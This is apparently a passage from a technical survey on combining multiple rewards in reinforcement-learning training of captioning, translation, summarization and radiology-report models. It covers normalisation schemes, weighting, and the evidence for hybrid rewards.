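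A reward term's average doesn't affect the advantage. For example, once every sampled report has the right section headers, a header check adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out, whatever its weight. A term's scale matters a great deal because it changes the spread of the term's values. CIDEr-D runs up to 10 and BLEU only up to 1, so CIDEr-D will usually determine most of the advantage if the two are added with equal weights.

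Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using BLEURT as a reward for accuracy and a second reward for readability. Readability varied more between samples. When the two rewards were simply added, a small Llama model learned to raise readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped using Japanese characters at all. One output was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. Across the test set, training raised this model's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.60. A language model acting as judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

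Correlation between terms also changes their influence. BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 count matches of up to one, two, three and four words, and they mostly rise and fall together. Suppose a reward adds all four to a fact check that is unrelated to them, with every term scaled to the same spread and a correlation of 0.9 between each pair of BLEU scores. By the formula above, each BLEU score then has a correlation of 0.93 with the advantage, and the fact check has 0.25, because word overlap is counted four times. With only one BLEU score in the sum, both terms would have 0.71. Giving each of the four BLEU scores a quarter of its original weight restores the fact check to 0.72. The hybrid reward of Xu and colleagues for X-ray reports includes all four BLEU scores among its seven metrics.

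*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a different problem. Rewards that pull in opposite directions can cancel in the sum and leave almost no spread, so GRPO divides by a standard deviation close to zero. Accuracy and coverage can conflict in this way, since a longer text covers more and contains more errors. If three texts score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for accuracy and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.92 for coverage, their totals are 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02, and their advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. The update then favours the least accurate text because of a difference of 0.02, which could easily be a grading error.

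### Normalising each reward separately

A direct remedy for unequal spreads is to normalise each reward before adding. Ichihara and colleagues proposed this in 2025, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a version at the chip company Nvidia that Ye, Saveris and colleagues later applied to captions. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, first applies GRPO's advantage formula to each reward $k$ separately, which gives each text $j$ in a group an advantage $A_k^{(j)}$ for that reward. It then adds these with their weights, and rescales the result by the mean and standard deviation over the whole training batch:

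$$A^{(j)} = \sum_k \lambda_k A_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = \frac{A^{(j)} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The batch step keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge.

The following example has three sampled texts that differ widely in accuracy but hardly at all in fluency. Both rewards have a weight of 1. The example omits the batch step because it changes neither the signs nor the ranking.

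| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fluency | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Raw sum | 1.40 | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Advantage from the raw sum (GRPO) | 1.26 | −0.07 | −1.19 |
| Accuracy, normalised | 1.22 | 0.00 | −1.22 |
| Fluency, normalised | −0.93 | −0.46 | 1.39 |
| Sum of the two (GDPO) | **0.30** | **−0.46** | **0.16** |

Adding the raw scores ranks the texts by accuracy alone. The most accurate text happens to be the least fluent, so the correlation between fluency and the advantage is −0.93, and this update makes the model less fluent. With separate normalisation, both rewards have the same correlation with the advantage, 0.17. It is low because texts in this group that score high on one reward tend to score low on the other.

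Fluency now affects the result, but Text 3, in which nine out of ten claims are false, gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while Text 2 becomes less likely. For any one group, GDPO is still a weighted sum of the raw scores, with each weight divided by that reward's spread, so here 0.01 points of fluency count as much as 0.076 points of accuracy.

That exchange may be reasonable if the differences in fluency are real, but it is harmful if they are noise from the grader. Normalisation treats both cases the same way and, as in ordinary GRPO, can make tiny differences count as much as large ones. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four texts in which one reward is nearly constant and varies only by random errors of 0.05. Normalisation inflates the errors to 1.41, close to the 1.73 that the best text earns on the reward with real differences, and the best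 text no longer ranks first.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with GRPO's normalisation, the lower limit on the update's error is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the reward's standard deviation halves and the noise stays the same, that limit quadruples. This matters for long texts because current models rarely write ungrammatical sentences, so a fluency score may well be nearly constant within a group.

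Outliers can also distort normalised scores. Five texts with fluency scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.10 get normalised scores of 0.41, 0.47, 0.53, 0.59 and −2.00, so the gap between the one broken text and the others covers most of the range. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a normalisation based partly on rank, which shrinks such gaps.

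In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the benefits mostly outweighed these risks. They argue that GRPO loses information when it combines rewards. With two texts and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives the better text the same advantage whether it wins on one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for winning on both. When they trained language models to call software tools in a required format, a small model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, another small model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, both below its 29.8% before training. For larger models, GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO on some other benchmarks.

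These tasks have rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer or a valid format, so grading noise is less of a concern than when a language model grades style. Ichihara and colleagues' translation task is closer to captioning. When each reward was normalised separately, the Llama model scored 0.66 on BLEURT and 0.69 on readability, both slightly above the untrained model, and the judge preferred its translations 68.8% of the time.

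### Choosing the weights

Normalising each reward separately doesn't determine how much weight accuracy should get relative to fluency. Many developers set the weights by hand, which makes their preference explicit. A grid search tries every combination from a list of values and keeps the best, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of metrics. Seven metrics with five possible weights each make 5^7, or 78,125, combinations, and each one needs its own training run. Xu and colleagues therefore used a greedy search, which tunes one weight at a time. It needs far fewer training runs, but it can miss a combination that improves results only when two weights change together.

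Any search for the weights also needs a measure of which trained model is best. If that measure is an overlap metric, the search finds the weights that raise overlap most, and the hybrid reward has the same fault it was meant to fix.

Even a carefully chosen weight may have little effect when one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly in under 4,000 tokens, with one reward for each goal. A related model trained this way learned within about 100 steps to keep its answers short, and its accuracy dropped at first. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

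It worked better to gate the length reward, so that a short answer earned credit only if it was also correct. Under GDPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate in place, changing the weight of the length reward had the expected effect. A similar gate could stop a captioning model from earning a fluency reward when its claims are false, though Liu and colleagues didn't test captions.

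Since some goals are learned faster than others, the best weights may also change during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, update each weight from the gradients:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i \exp\left( \frac{\eta}{\mu} \, \Big\langle \nabla J_i, \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle \right)$$

and then rescale all weights so that they add up to 1. $J_i$ is the expected value of reward $i$, and $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the speed of the change. The angle brackets measure how far a step that improves goal $i$ also improves the goals taken together. A goal gains weight if it still has much to learn or if learning it helps the others.

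One study trained a model to give mathematical answers that were correct, short and clearly laid out, adjusting the weights of these rewards during training. With GRPO, the model reached 83.6% accuracy, the same as with the best of three fixed weightings, but its answers averaged 650 tokens instead of 831. The weight for brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. The method helped little with two other models for which shorter answers always meant lower accuracy.

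It is also expensive, because it needs a separate gradient for every reward. He and colleagues measured 159% to 189% more time per training step with two rewards. Their own method, SAW, adds less than 3%. It sets each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

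A reward that has become nearly constant then loses most of its weight. If a whole batch looked like the three texts in the table, accuracy would get a weight of 0.89 and fluency 0.11. When SAW is combined with GDPO, it multiplies these weights by the number of rewards, and the three texts get advantages of 1.98, −0.10 and −1.88. The ranking follows accuracy again, so SAW has reversed most of the effect of separate normalisation. This is right only if the differences in fluency were noise. A noisy grader with widely scattered scores would also gain weight, because the coefficient measures variation from any source.

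He and colleagues tested SAW on summaries of Reddit posts, using a language model to grade the summaries from 0 to 10. Adding SAW to GDPO raised the quality grade from 9.10 to 9.35 and the conciseness grade from 9.70 to 9.72. The same model also graded summaries during training, so the gain may partly reflect its grading biases.

### What a weighted sum cannot do

A weighted sum lets a gain in one term offset a loss in another, whatever the weights. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for coverage, a text that loses 0.3 points of accuracy but gains 0.5 points of coverage keeps the same reward. A given drop in accuracy also lowers the reward by the same amount whether the report is mostly right or mostly wrong. A doctor reading the report would be unlikely to accept that, because more coverage is worth little once most of the statements are wrong.

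A weighted sum also can't reach every possible trade-off. Suppose a model can write three kinds of report about an X-ray:

| Report | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Short and cautious | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Long and speculative | 0.30 | 0.90 |

None of the three reports beats another on both accuracy and coverage, so they form what is called a Pareto front. With equal weights of 0.5, the balanced report earns 0.55 and the other two earn 0.60 each. Moving weight towards accuracy raises the cautious report's reward, and moving it towards coverage raises the speculative one's. The balanced report earns 0.55 either way, which is always less than one of the others, so no pair of weights that add up to 1 will train a model to write it.

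One reason Lu and colleagues give for changing the weights during training is that fixed weights miss the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards, as this one does. Averages over many texts can hide the problem. A model that wrote the cautious report half the time and the speculative one the other half would average 0.60 on both measures, better than the balanced report, but each patient would still get a lopsided one.

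Other formulas can favour balance. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the balanced report gets 0.55 and the others get 0.30. If the reward is the product of the scores, the balanced report gets 0.30 and the others get 0.27. But taking the lower score doesn't reward improvement in the higher one, and multiplying gives almost no credit for better coverage while accuracy is close to zero.

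## Does mixing CIDEr with other overlap metrics or with cross-entropy training help?

The earliest hybrid rewards for captions were sums of overlap metrics. Rennie and colleagues tried such mixes in 2016 without beating CIDEr alone. They didn't report scores for the mixes, but their single-metric results suggest that mixing could have added little. If training directly on a metric gives roughly the best score the network can reach on it, a mix could have gained at most 1.3 points of BLEU, 0.4 of METEOR and 1.1 of ROUGE-L over training on CIDEr alone, and would probably have lowered the CIDEr score.

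### SPICE and CIDEr together

Around the same time, a group at Oxford and Google got a better result from a similar mix. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a simple captioning network on this reward:

$$r = 0.5\,\text{BLEU-1} + 0.5\,\text{BLEU-2} + \text{BLEU-3} + \text{BLEU-4} + \text{CIDEr} + 5\,\text{METEOR} + 2\,\text{ROUGE}$$

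The weights were chosen to bring the metrics to about the same size. This evens out their averages, but some metrics may still influence training more than others.

Their training method also differed from SCST by giving each word its own credit. After each word of a sampled caption, the model finished the sentence several times, and the average reward of these endings served as that word's value. The table gives scores from the COCO server in November 2016, multiplied by 100.

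| Trained on | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU (up to 4-grams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 94.7 | 25.1 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| CIDEr | 99.5 | 24.9 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE | 101.3 | 25.7 | 55.0 | 33.2 |
| SPICE + CIDEr (SPIDEr) | 100.0 | 25.1 | 54.4 | 32.2 |

Training on the mix of four metrics produced a higher CIDEr score than training on CIDEr alone. This may reflect a weak CIDEr run rather than an advantage of the mix, because training on CIDEr gained only 4.8 points here, compared with 15.4 for Rennie and colleagues.

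Liu and colleagues were more interested in SPICE, which had matched human rankings of captioning systems much better than CIDEr, but SPICE failed as the only reward. For a picture of a fire truck, the model described a red double-decker bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" and continued until it reached the 30-word limit. SPICE doesn't penalize bad grammar as long as the parser can handle it, and it probably doesn't penalize repetition either.

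They concluded from this failure that a metric used as a reward should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those captions. SPICE gives such captions high scores, but it also gives high scores to captions that people don't consider good.

Their remedy was SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights. CIDEr helps with fluency because it rewards word sequences that people actually use, although training on it has also produced captions ending in "with a". With SPIDEr as the reward, the fire truck caption became "a red fire truck is on a city street", while the mix of four overlap metrics still led to a caption describing a red bus.

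As a check on whether people agreed, three experienced raters judged each caption for 492 random images from the COCO test set as bad, okay, good or excellent. Each caption received the majority rating. A caption was bad if it missed the main subject or contained an obviously invented object.

- After cross-entropy training alone, 38% of captions were better than bad.
- Both mixed rewards did significantly better than that, and SPIDEr beat the mix of four overlap metrics by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014).
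- Captions by people, rated separately on 505 other pictures, reached 87%.

The model trained on the four overlap metrics scored higher on all of them, but people rated its captions lower. The other model's lead in the human ratings was small, at 4 points, or about 20 pictures.

The study can't show that adding SPICE to CIDEr helps, because the raters saw no captions from the model trained on CIDEr alone. The SPICE term may also have had little influence. SPICE scores on COCO are around 0.2 and CIDEr scores around 1, so with equal weights CIDEr probably accounted for most of the differences in reward between samples. Liu and colleagues report that weighting SPICE more heavily raised SPICE scores slightly and lowered all the overlap metrics.

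### Keeping some cross-entropy training

Another way to protect fluency is to keep training on human text alongside the reward. Ranzato and colleagues used cross-entropy for the first words of each caption and reinforcement learning for the rest, then gradually shortened the cross-entropy part until the reward covered the whole caption. Liu and colleagues found this schedule fragile. Their first attempt, with the same four-metric mix as the reward, scored 92.4 on CIDEr, below cross-entropy training alone. With a better optimizer, the best of ten runs scored 99.1.

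Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, added the two losses instead and kept both throughout the second stage. They trained with SCST to summarize news articles, using ROUGE-L as the reward. The summaries in the CNN/Daily Mail collection average 53 tokens, about five times the length of a COCO caption. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10. The raters saw the article, the reference and the competing summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which.

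| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | **41.16** | **39.08** | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | **7.04** | **7.45** |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores produced by far the least readable summaries, which typically had a string of short, broken sentences near the end. One summary about a Formula 1 race began well but broke down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." and finally into single words such as "In" and "And". It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the mixed model's summary scored 44.0. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a fragment can count as a match without belonging to a sentence. A trial with ROUGE-2 as the reward had similar problems. Its summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

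Later researchers put readability ahead of scores. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the reward-only model out of its comparison table because of the readability problem. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) kept the mixed loss and changed the reward.

The mixed model was more readable than the reward-only model but scored lower on ROUGE-L. On CNN/Daily Mail, it kept about 40% of the reward-only model's ROUGE-L gain over cross-entropy training. On a second collection, from the New York Times, it kept 94%, though nobody rated those summaries. Raters scored the mixed model 2.9 points higher than the reward-only model for readability, but only about 0.3 points higher than plain cross-entropy training on both rating scales. Paulus and colleagues report no significance test for the smaller difference.

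With $\gamma = 0.9984$, the reward loss has 624 times the weight of the cross-entropy loss, but the effective imbalance is smaller because the gradient of the reward loss also scales with the advantage. If a sampled summary beats the greedy one by 0.05 in ROUGE-L, the reward's effect on a word is about 31 times that of cross-entropy. Even that overstates the imbalance, because the gradients from good and bad samples partly cancel, while cross-entropy always pushes the model towards wording that a person chose. This is probably why such a small share of cross-entropy was enough to keep the sentences whole.

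Mixed training did not keep the summaries factually accurate. The mixed model's summary of the same race states that Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the 11 races are part of Nico Rosberg's record against his own team-mate, Lewis Hamilton. The raters scored readability and how well a summary captured the important parts of the article, so neither rating measured such errors separately.

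### Accuracy against variety

Cross-entropy training also preserves variety in captions. Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, studied how much variety remains as the weight on CIDEr rises. They trained two captioning networks on the cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss from a CIDEr reward, with $\lambda$ from 0 to 20. Each model generated ten captions for each of 5,000 test pictures.

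Their measure of accuracy was the average CIDEr score of the ten captions. For diversity, they computed CIDEr between every pair of the ten and arranged the results in a table, or matrix. The eigenvalues $e_1 \ge e_2 \ge \dots$ of this matrix indicate how many independent groups of captions it contains, and the diversity score is

$$\text{div} = -\log_m \frac{\sqrt{e_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sqrt{e_i}}$$

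where $m$ is the number of captions. Ten identical captions score 0, and ten that share no n-grams score 1. Five copies of one caption and five of a completely different one score 0.30. In a check with 100 pictures, this measure had a correlation of 0.62 with diversity ratings from crowdworkers.

As $\lambda$ rose, accuracy increased and diversity fell, until several of the ten captions were the same. With cross-entropy alone, the captions varied widely but often contained wrong words, because the model spread its probability over too many options. Wang and Chan found the best balance at $\lambda = 5$, which came closer to human captions on accuracy and diversity together. This corresponds to $\gamma = 0.83$, where the two gradients are equally strong if a typical advantage is 0.20.

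This is good evidence that the weight controls a trade-off, but weaker evidence that the captions improved, because "accuracy" here means CIDEr, the score the models were trained on. Variety across ten captions also has limited value to someone who reads one report. It matters more during training, which compares a model's samples and so needs them to differ.

### Seven metrics for X-ray reports

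The most thorough attempt to mix overlap metrics for long text is HReMRG-MR, a 2022 system by Xu and colleagues that writes chest X-ray reports. They argued that no single metric can measure the quality of a long text, and that CIDEr had only been shown to work on short captions. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven scores: BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr.

The training data came from two public collections, IU X-Ray with 3,111 reports and MIMIC-CXR with 76,724 pairs of images and their reports. The model trained with cross-entropy for 60 passes through the data, then with SCST for up to 60 more.

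To find the weights, they start with all seven at 1 and raise each in turn to see which metric matters most. They try values up to 5 for that metric, fix the best, and move on to the remaining metrics. By their formula, the search takes $20 + 7n$ trials for $n$ possible values. With five values, that is 55 trials, compared with 78,125 for a full grid. They don't report the final weights.

The system also has a repetition penalty, adapted from the one by Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues. Before the model picks a word, the penalty lowers the word's log-probability according to $n_w$, the number of times the word has already completed the same 3-gram:

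$$\log p_w \leftarrow \log p_w - (1 - e^{-n_w})$$

One earlier occurrence multiplies the word's unnormalised probability by 0.53, and two multiply it by 0.42. The penalty levels off, with the factor never falling below 0.37, although Xu and colleagues describe it as exponential. It is much milder than the older penalty, which cut a word's odds to 14% after one occurrence and 2% after two. The newer penalty applies to the greedy report that SCST uses for comparison.

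Xu and colleagues add up the same seven metrics with equal weights to get an overall score, which the table shows. The first five rows use the same network and differ only in the reward.

| Training | IU X-Ray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr alone | 1.932 | 1.800 |
| BLEU-2 alone | 2.068 | 2.185 |
| BLEU-4 alone | 1.892 | 2.192 |
| Seven metrics, equal weights | 2.074 | 2.196 |
| Seven metrics, searched weights | 2.114 | 2.198 |
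| The same, with a new attention mechanism | 2.160 | 2.209 |
| The same, with the repetition penalty as well | **2.211** | **2.230** |

The searched mix clearly beats CIDEr alone, but its lead on IU X-Ray is smaller than it appears in the paper. The paper prints a total of 1.800 for CIDEr alone, but the seven scores in that row add up to 1.932, which cuts the lead from 0.314 to 0.182. The METEOR row has the opposite error, with a printed total of 1.950 and scores that add up to 1.801, so some totals may be in the wrong rows.

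A single BLEU reward achieves most of that lead. Replacing CIDEr with BLEU-2 alone gives three quarters of the improvement on IU X-Ray, and replacing it with BLEU-4 alone gives nearly all of it on MIMIC-CXR. The searched mix beats the best single metric by 0.046 on IU X-Ray and 0.006 on MIMIC-CXR. BLEU rewards also do well partly because four of the seven evaluation scores are versions of BLEU, which together make up just over half of the total.

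The attention mechanism mattered more than the mix of rewards. When Xu and colleagues removed it but kept the hybrid reward, the total on IU X-Ray fell from 2.114 to 1.735. Adding the repetition penalty raised the total by 0.030 or 0.051, depending on the type of attention, which is about as much as the mix gained over BLEU-2. They don't report how many repeated phrases the penalty removed.

### Could the gain be chance?

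A smaller experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some idea of how much their totals vary by chance. To check their weight search, they limited the reward to BLEU-4, CIDEr and METEOR and trained a model on IU X-Ray for every combination of weights from 1 to 3. The search found the same best combination in 8 trials as the full grid did in 27.

The grid includes the weights 1:1:1, 2:2:2 and 3:3:3, which are the same mix at three scales. The scale of the reward should hardly matter, because the chosen optimizer, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Yet the three models' total scores are 2.031, 2.047 and 1.993, respectively. This spread of 0.055 is larger than the 0.046 difference between the searched seven-metric mix and BLEU-2 alone.

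Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, and the IU X-Ray test set has only about 620 reports. Totals on the much larger MIMIC-CXR are probably less noisy, but the gain there is far smaller. Keeping the highest of 55 noisy totals also tends to select a run that scored well partly by chance. Repeating the best configurations several times with different random seeds would show whether the gains exceed the noise, but the published tables give only one total per configuration.

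The survey *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (2024) credits Xu and colleagues with finding that BLEU-4, METEOR and CIDEr together work best, but their 2022 results don't support this. In the 2022 paper, these three appear together only in the check of the search method. Their best total was 2.083, below the 2.114 of the seven-metric mix, which Xu and colleagues cite as a reason to use all seven. The survey cites the later journal version, so a changed experiment could explain the difference.

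### What seven overlap scores have in common

Even a reliable gain in the total would not show that the reports got better. All seven metrics compare words with the same reference, so highly correlated terms mostly count the same evidence again. In an example from Wang and Chan, the reference is "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field". One caption rewords it correctly, and the other is false. The table rescales CIDEr so that every metric has a maximum of 1.

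| Caption | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "some guys are playing football on a grassy ground" | 0.417 | 0.317 | 0.310 | 0.489 | 0.441 |
| "a group of people are watching TV" | 0.417 | 0.317 | 0.270 | 0.553 | 0.072 |

BLEU gives the two captions the same score at all four lengths, and ROUGE-L gives the false one the higher score. CIDEr is the only metric in the table that separates them clearly, so adding the others would weaken the only useful signal in this case. In other cases CIDEr fails, as with the false caption about a cat on a red couch. But there too the false caption shares longer word sequences with the reference, so BLEU and ROUGE-L would also fail.

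Xu and colleagues did not check the reports clinically or ask readers to rate them. When they call a report more accurate, they explain that it has "more correctly matched terms". Such a report can still be medically wrong. For the X-ray with a borderline enlarged heart, the full system called the heart size normal and left out the nodular densities. The model trained on CIDEr alone made the same two errors and also left out the degenerative changes in the spine, which the full system mentioned.

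A version trained with the hybrid reward but without the repetition penalty twice reported a finding in the left lung, but wrote a placeholder instead of naming it. The system uses this placeholder for words that occur fewer than five times in the data. Xu and colleagues kept only 776 different words for IU X-Ray, so the model might be unable to name a rare diagnosis whatever the reward.

They acknowledged that medical reports needed a better metric and left this to future work. Li and colleagues already had a partial one in 2018, which counted correct abnormality terms. By 2025, researchers were adding clinical terms to the reward itself. *Beyond N-grams* (2025) combines three levels, which are word overlap, medical concepts and overall meaning.

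*Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still uses a mix of overlap metrics and some cross-entropy training, but gives both little weight. Cross-entropy has a weight of 0.01 in the loss. In the reward, overlap has a weight of 0.1, and the other 0.9 goes to whether the report identifies the right findings. The overlap part no longer includes CIDEr. It follows *LHR-RFL* (Fu, Hua and colleagues, 2025), with weights of 5/11 for BLEU-4, 5/11 for METEOR and 1/11 for ROUGE-L.

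## Does adding a reward for facts or meaning help?

Overlap scores can treat a false word and an unusual true word alike, and combining several such scores doesn't change that. Some hybrid rewards therefore also check facts or meaning, such as whether a caption follows from a reference, whether it fits the picture, or whether a report names the right diseases. In most published tests, adding such a check made the text more accurate or more specific. Using it as the only reward sometimes produced barely readable text.

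### Captions that don't follow from a reference

Pasunuru and Bansal's CIDEnt reward for video captions uses the conditional penalty described earlier. A neural classifier estimates the probability that a sampled caption follows logically from a human reference caption. If the highest probability over all references is below 0.33, the reward is CIDEr minus 0.45. Otherwise, it is CIDEr alone.

The penalty is roughly the average CIDEr score after cross-entropy training on MSR-VTT, a collection of 10,000 videos with 20 references each. The classifier has three labels (follows, contradicts, neither), so a probability below 0.33 means one of the other two labels had a higher probability.

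A caption sampled during training shows why CIDEr needs a check on meaning. One reference describes a man and a woman swimming in a pool. The sampled caption, "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool", scored 1.93 on CIDEr but only 0.02 for entailment. Even after the penalty for low entailment, its reward was 1.48.

On MSR-VTT, CIDEr was 44.6 after cross-entropy training, 51.0 with CIDEr as the reward and 51.7 with CIDEnt. People compared captions from the two reward-trained models for 250 videos and found the CIDEnt caption more relevant in 18.4% of cases, the CIDEr caption more relevant in 11.6%, and no difference in the other 70%. For readability, each model won 2.8% of the comparisons. On YouTube2Text, CIDEnt training lowered CIDEr slightly, from 89.4 to 88.6, but people again found its captions more relevant more often, in 13.6% of cases versus 8.4%.

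The fact check therefore improved accuracy slightly without reducing fluency. It has a drawback for longer texts because the classifier doesn't have the video as input. A true detail that no reference mentions doesn't follow from any of them, so including it can lower the caption's reward by 0.45.

### Captions that fit only one picture

A second kind of term compares the caption with the picture itself. Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, wanted captions that would let a reader tell one picture from another. They subtracted a discriminability loss $D$ from CIDEr:

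$$r(c) = \text{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda D(c, I)$$

$$D(c, I) = \left[0.2 + \max_{c'} s(I, c') - s(I, c)\right]_+ + \left[0.2 + \max_{I'} s(I', c) - s(I, c)\right]_+$$

Here $s(I, c)$ is the similarity of picture $I$ and caption $c$ according to a separate network trained to match pictures with captions. $I'$ and $c'$ are the other pictures and captions in the same training batch of 128, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero only if the similarity between the caption and its picture is at least 0.2 higher than the similarity between either one and any alternative. A vague caption such as "a large airplane is flying in the sky" fits several pictures in the batch about equally well, so it loses reward.

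To test the captions, they showed five workers a caption with two similar COCO pictures and asked which picture it described. The last column gives the share of 1,000 pairs for which at least four of the five workers chose correctly. Random guessing would give 19%.

| Captions | CIDEr | SPICE | Right picture chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 122.0 | 21.3 | 59.1% |
| CIDEr | 126.0 | 22.6 | 56.0% |
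| CIDEr and discriminability, λ = 1 | 127.7 | 23.0 | 61.7% |
| CIDEr and discriminability, λ = 10 | 114.3 | 22.0 | 64.6% |
| Written by people | | | 82.4% |

With a weight of 1, the extra term improved every score in the table, including CIDEr. When the weight was 10, people identified more pictures, but some captions were less fluent. For example, the caption for a plane at dusk began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset".

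CIDEr was important for keeping the captions readable. When Luo and colleagues combined the discriminability loss with cross-entropy instead of CIDEr, giving discriminability a small weight had little effect, and a larger weight abruptly made the captions less fluent. They didn't use the discriminability loss alone because it doesn't directly penalise bad grammar.

### A reward without references

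Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, removed the references from the reward altogether. CLIP is a network trained on a very large number of pictures and texts from the web to recognise which ones belong together, and CLIPScore, described earlier, uses it to score captions. Their reward adds a grammar score to the CLIP score:

$$r(c) = 2.5 \max\left(\cos(I, c),\, 0\right) + 2\, g(c)$$

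The cosine compares CLIP's vectors for the picture and the caption. A small network on top of CLIP's text encoder produces the grammar score $g(c)$, which runs from 0 to 1. That network learned to tell human captions from copies with words repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled.

Researchers trained the same captioning model on COCO with different rewards. To measure how specific the captions were, they checked how often a CLIP-based image search ranked the right picture first.

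| Reward | CIDEr | Right picture found first |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr + CLIP | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIP + grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% |

Without the grammar term, the captions named many details but became ungrammatical. One caption for a picture of an airport ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". With the grammar term, the model wrote "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which includes the wet ground that the CIDEr-trained model left out.

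Adding a CLIP score to the CIDEr reward changed little, probably because CIDEr varied much more between samples and so determined most of the advantage.

Ten people compared captions from different models for 50 pictures from another dataset. They preferred the model trained with CLIP and grammar rewards to the one trained with CIDEr in 51.0% of comparisons and the reverse in 30.8%, even though the first model had scored 54 points lower on CIDEr. They also preferred it to the model trained only with cross-entropy, but by a smaller margin of 49.0% to 41.8%. Cho and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the model trained with the CLIP reward alone.

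### Correct findings in X-ray reports

A medical report allows a more direct check, because a program can extract its diagnoses and compare them with the radiologist's. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, used CheXpert, a rule-based program that marks each of a list of conditions as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. They trained with this reward:

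$$r = \text{CIDEr-D} + 10 \sum_{t} a_t$$

For each condition $t$, $a_t$ is 1 if the generated report and the radiologist's agree on whether it is present, and 0 if they disagree. $a_t$ is 0.5 if either report describes the condition as uncertain. A condition that a report doesn't mention counts as absent.

The table shows results on MIMIC-CXR. The study used 141,783 reports from this dataset. Accuracy is the share of conditions on which the generated report and the radiologist's report agree. Precision is the share of findings in the generated report that the radiologist also reported, and recall is the share of the radiologist's findings that the generated report includes.

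| Reward | CIDEr | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr only | 1.153 | 83.4% | 41.9% | 36.0% |
| Clinical only | 0.956 | 86.8% | 63.4% | 22.7% |
| Both | 1.046 | 86.7% | 58.6% | 23.7% |

The model trained only on CIDEr had the highest overlap, but its accuracy was only slightly above the 82.8% that would come from declaring every patient free of disease. A language model that never saw the X-rays still scored 0.716 on CIDEr.

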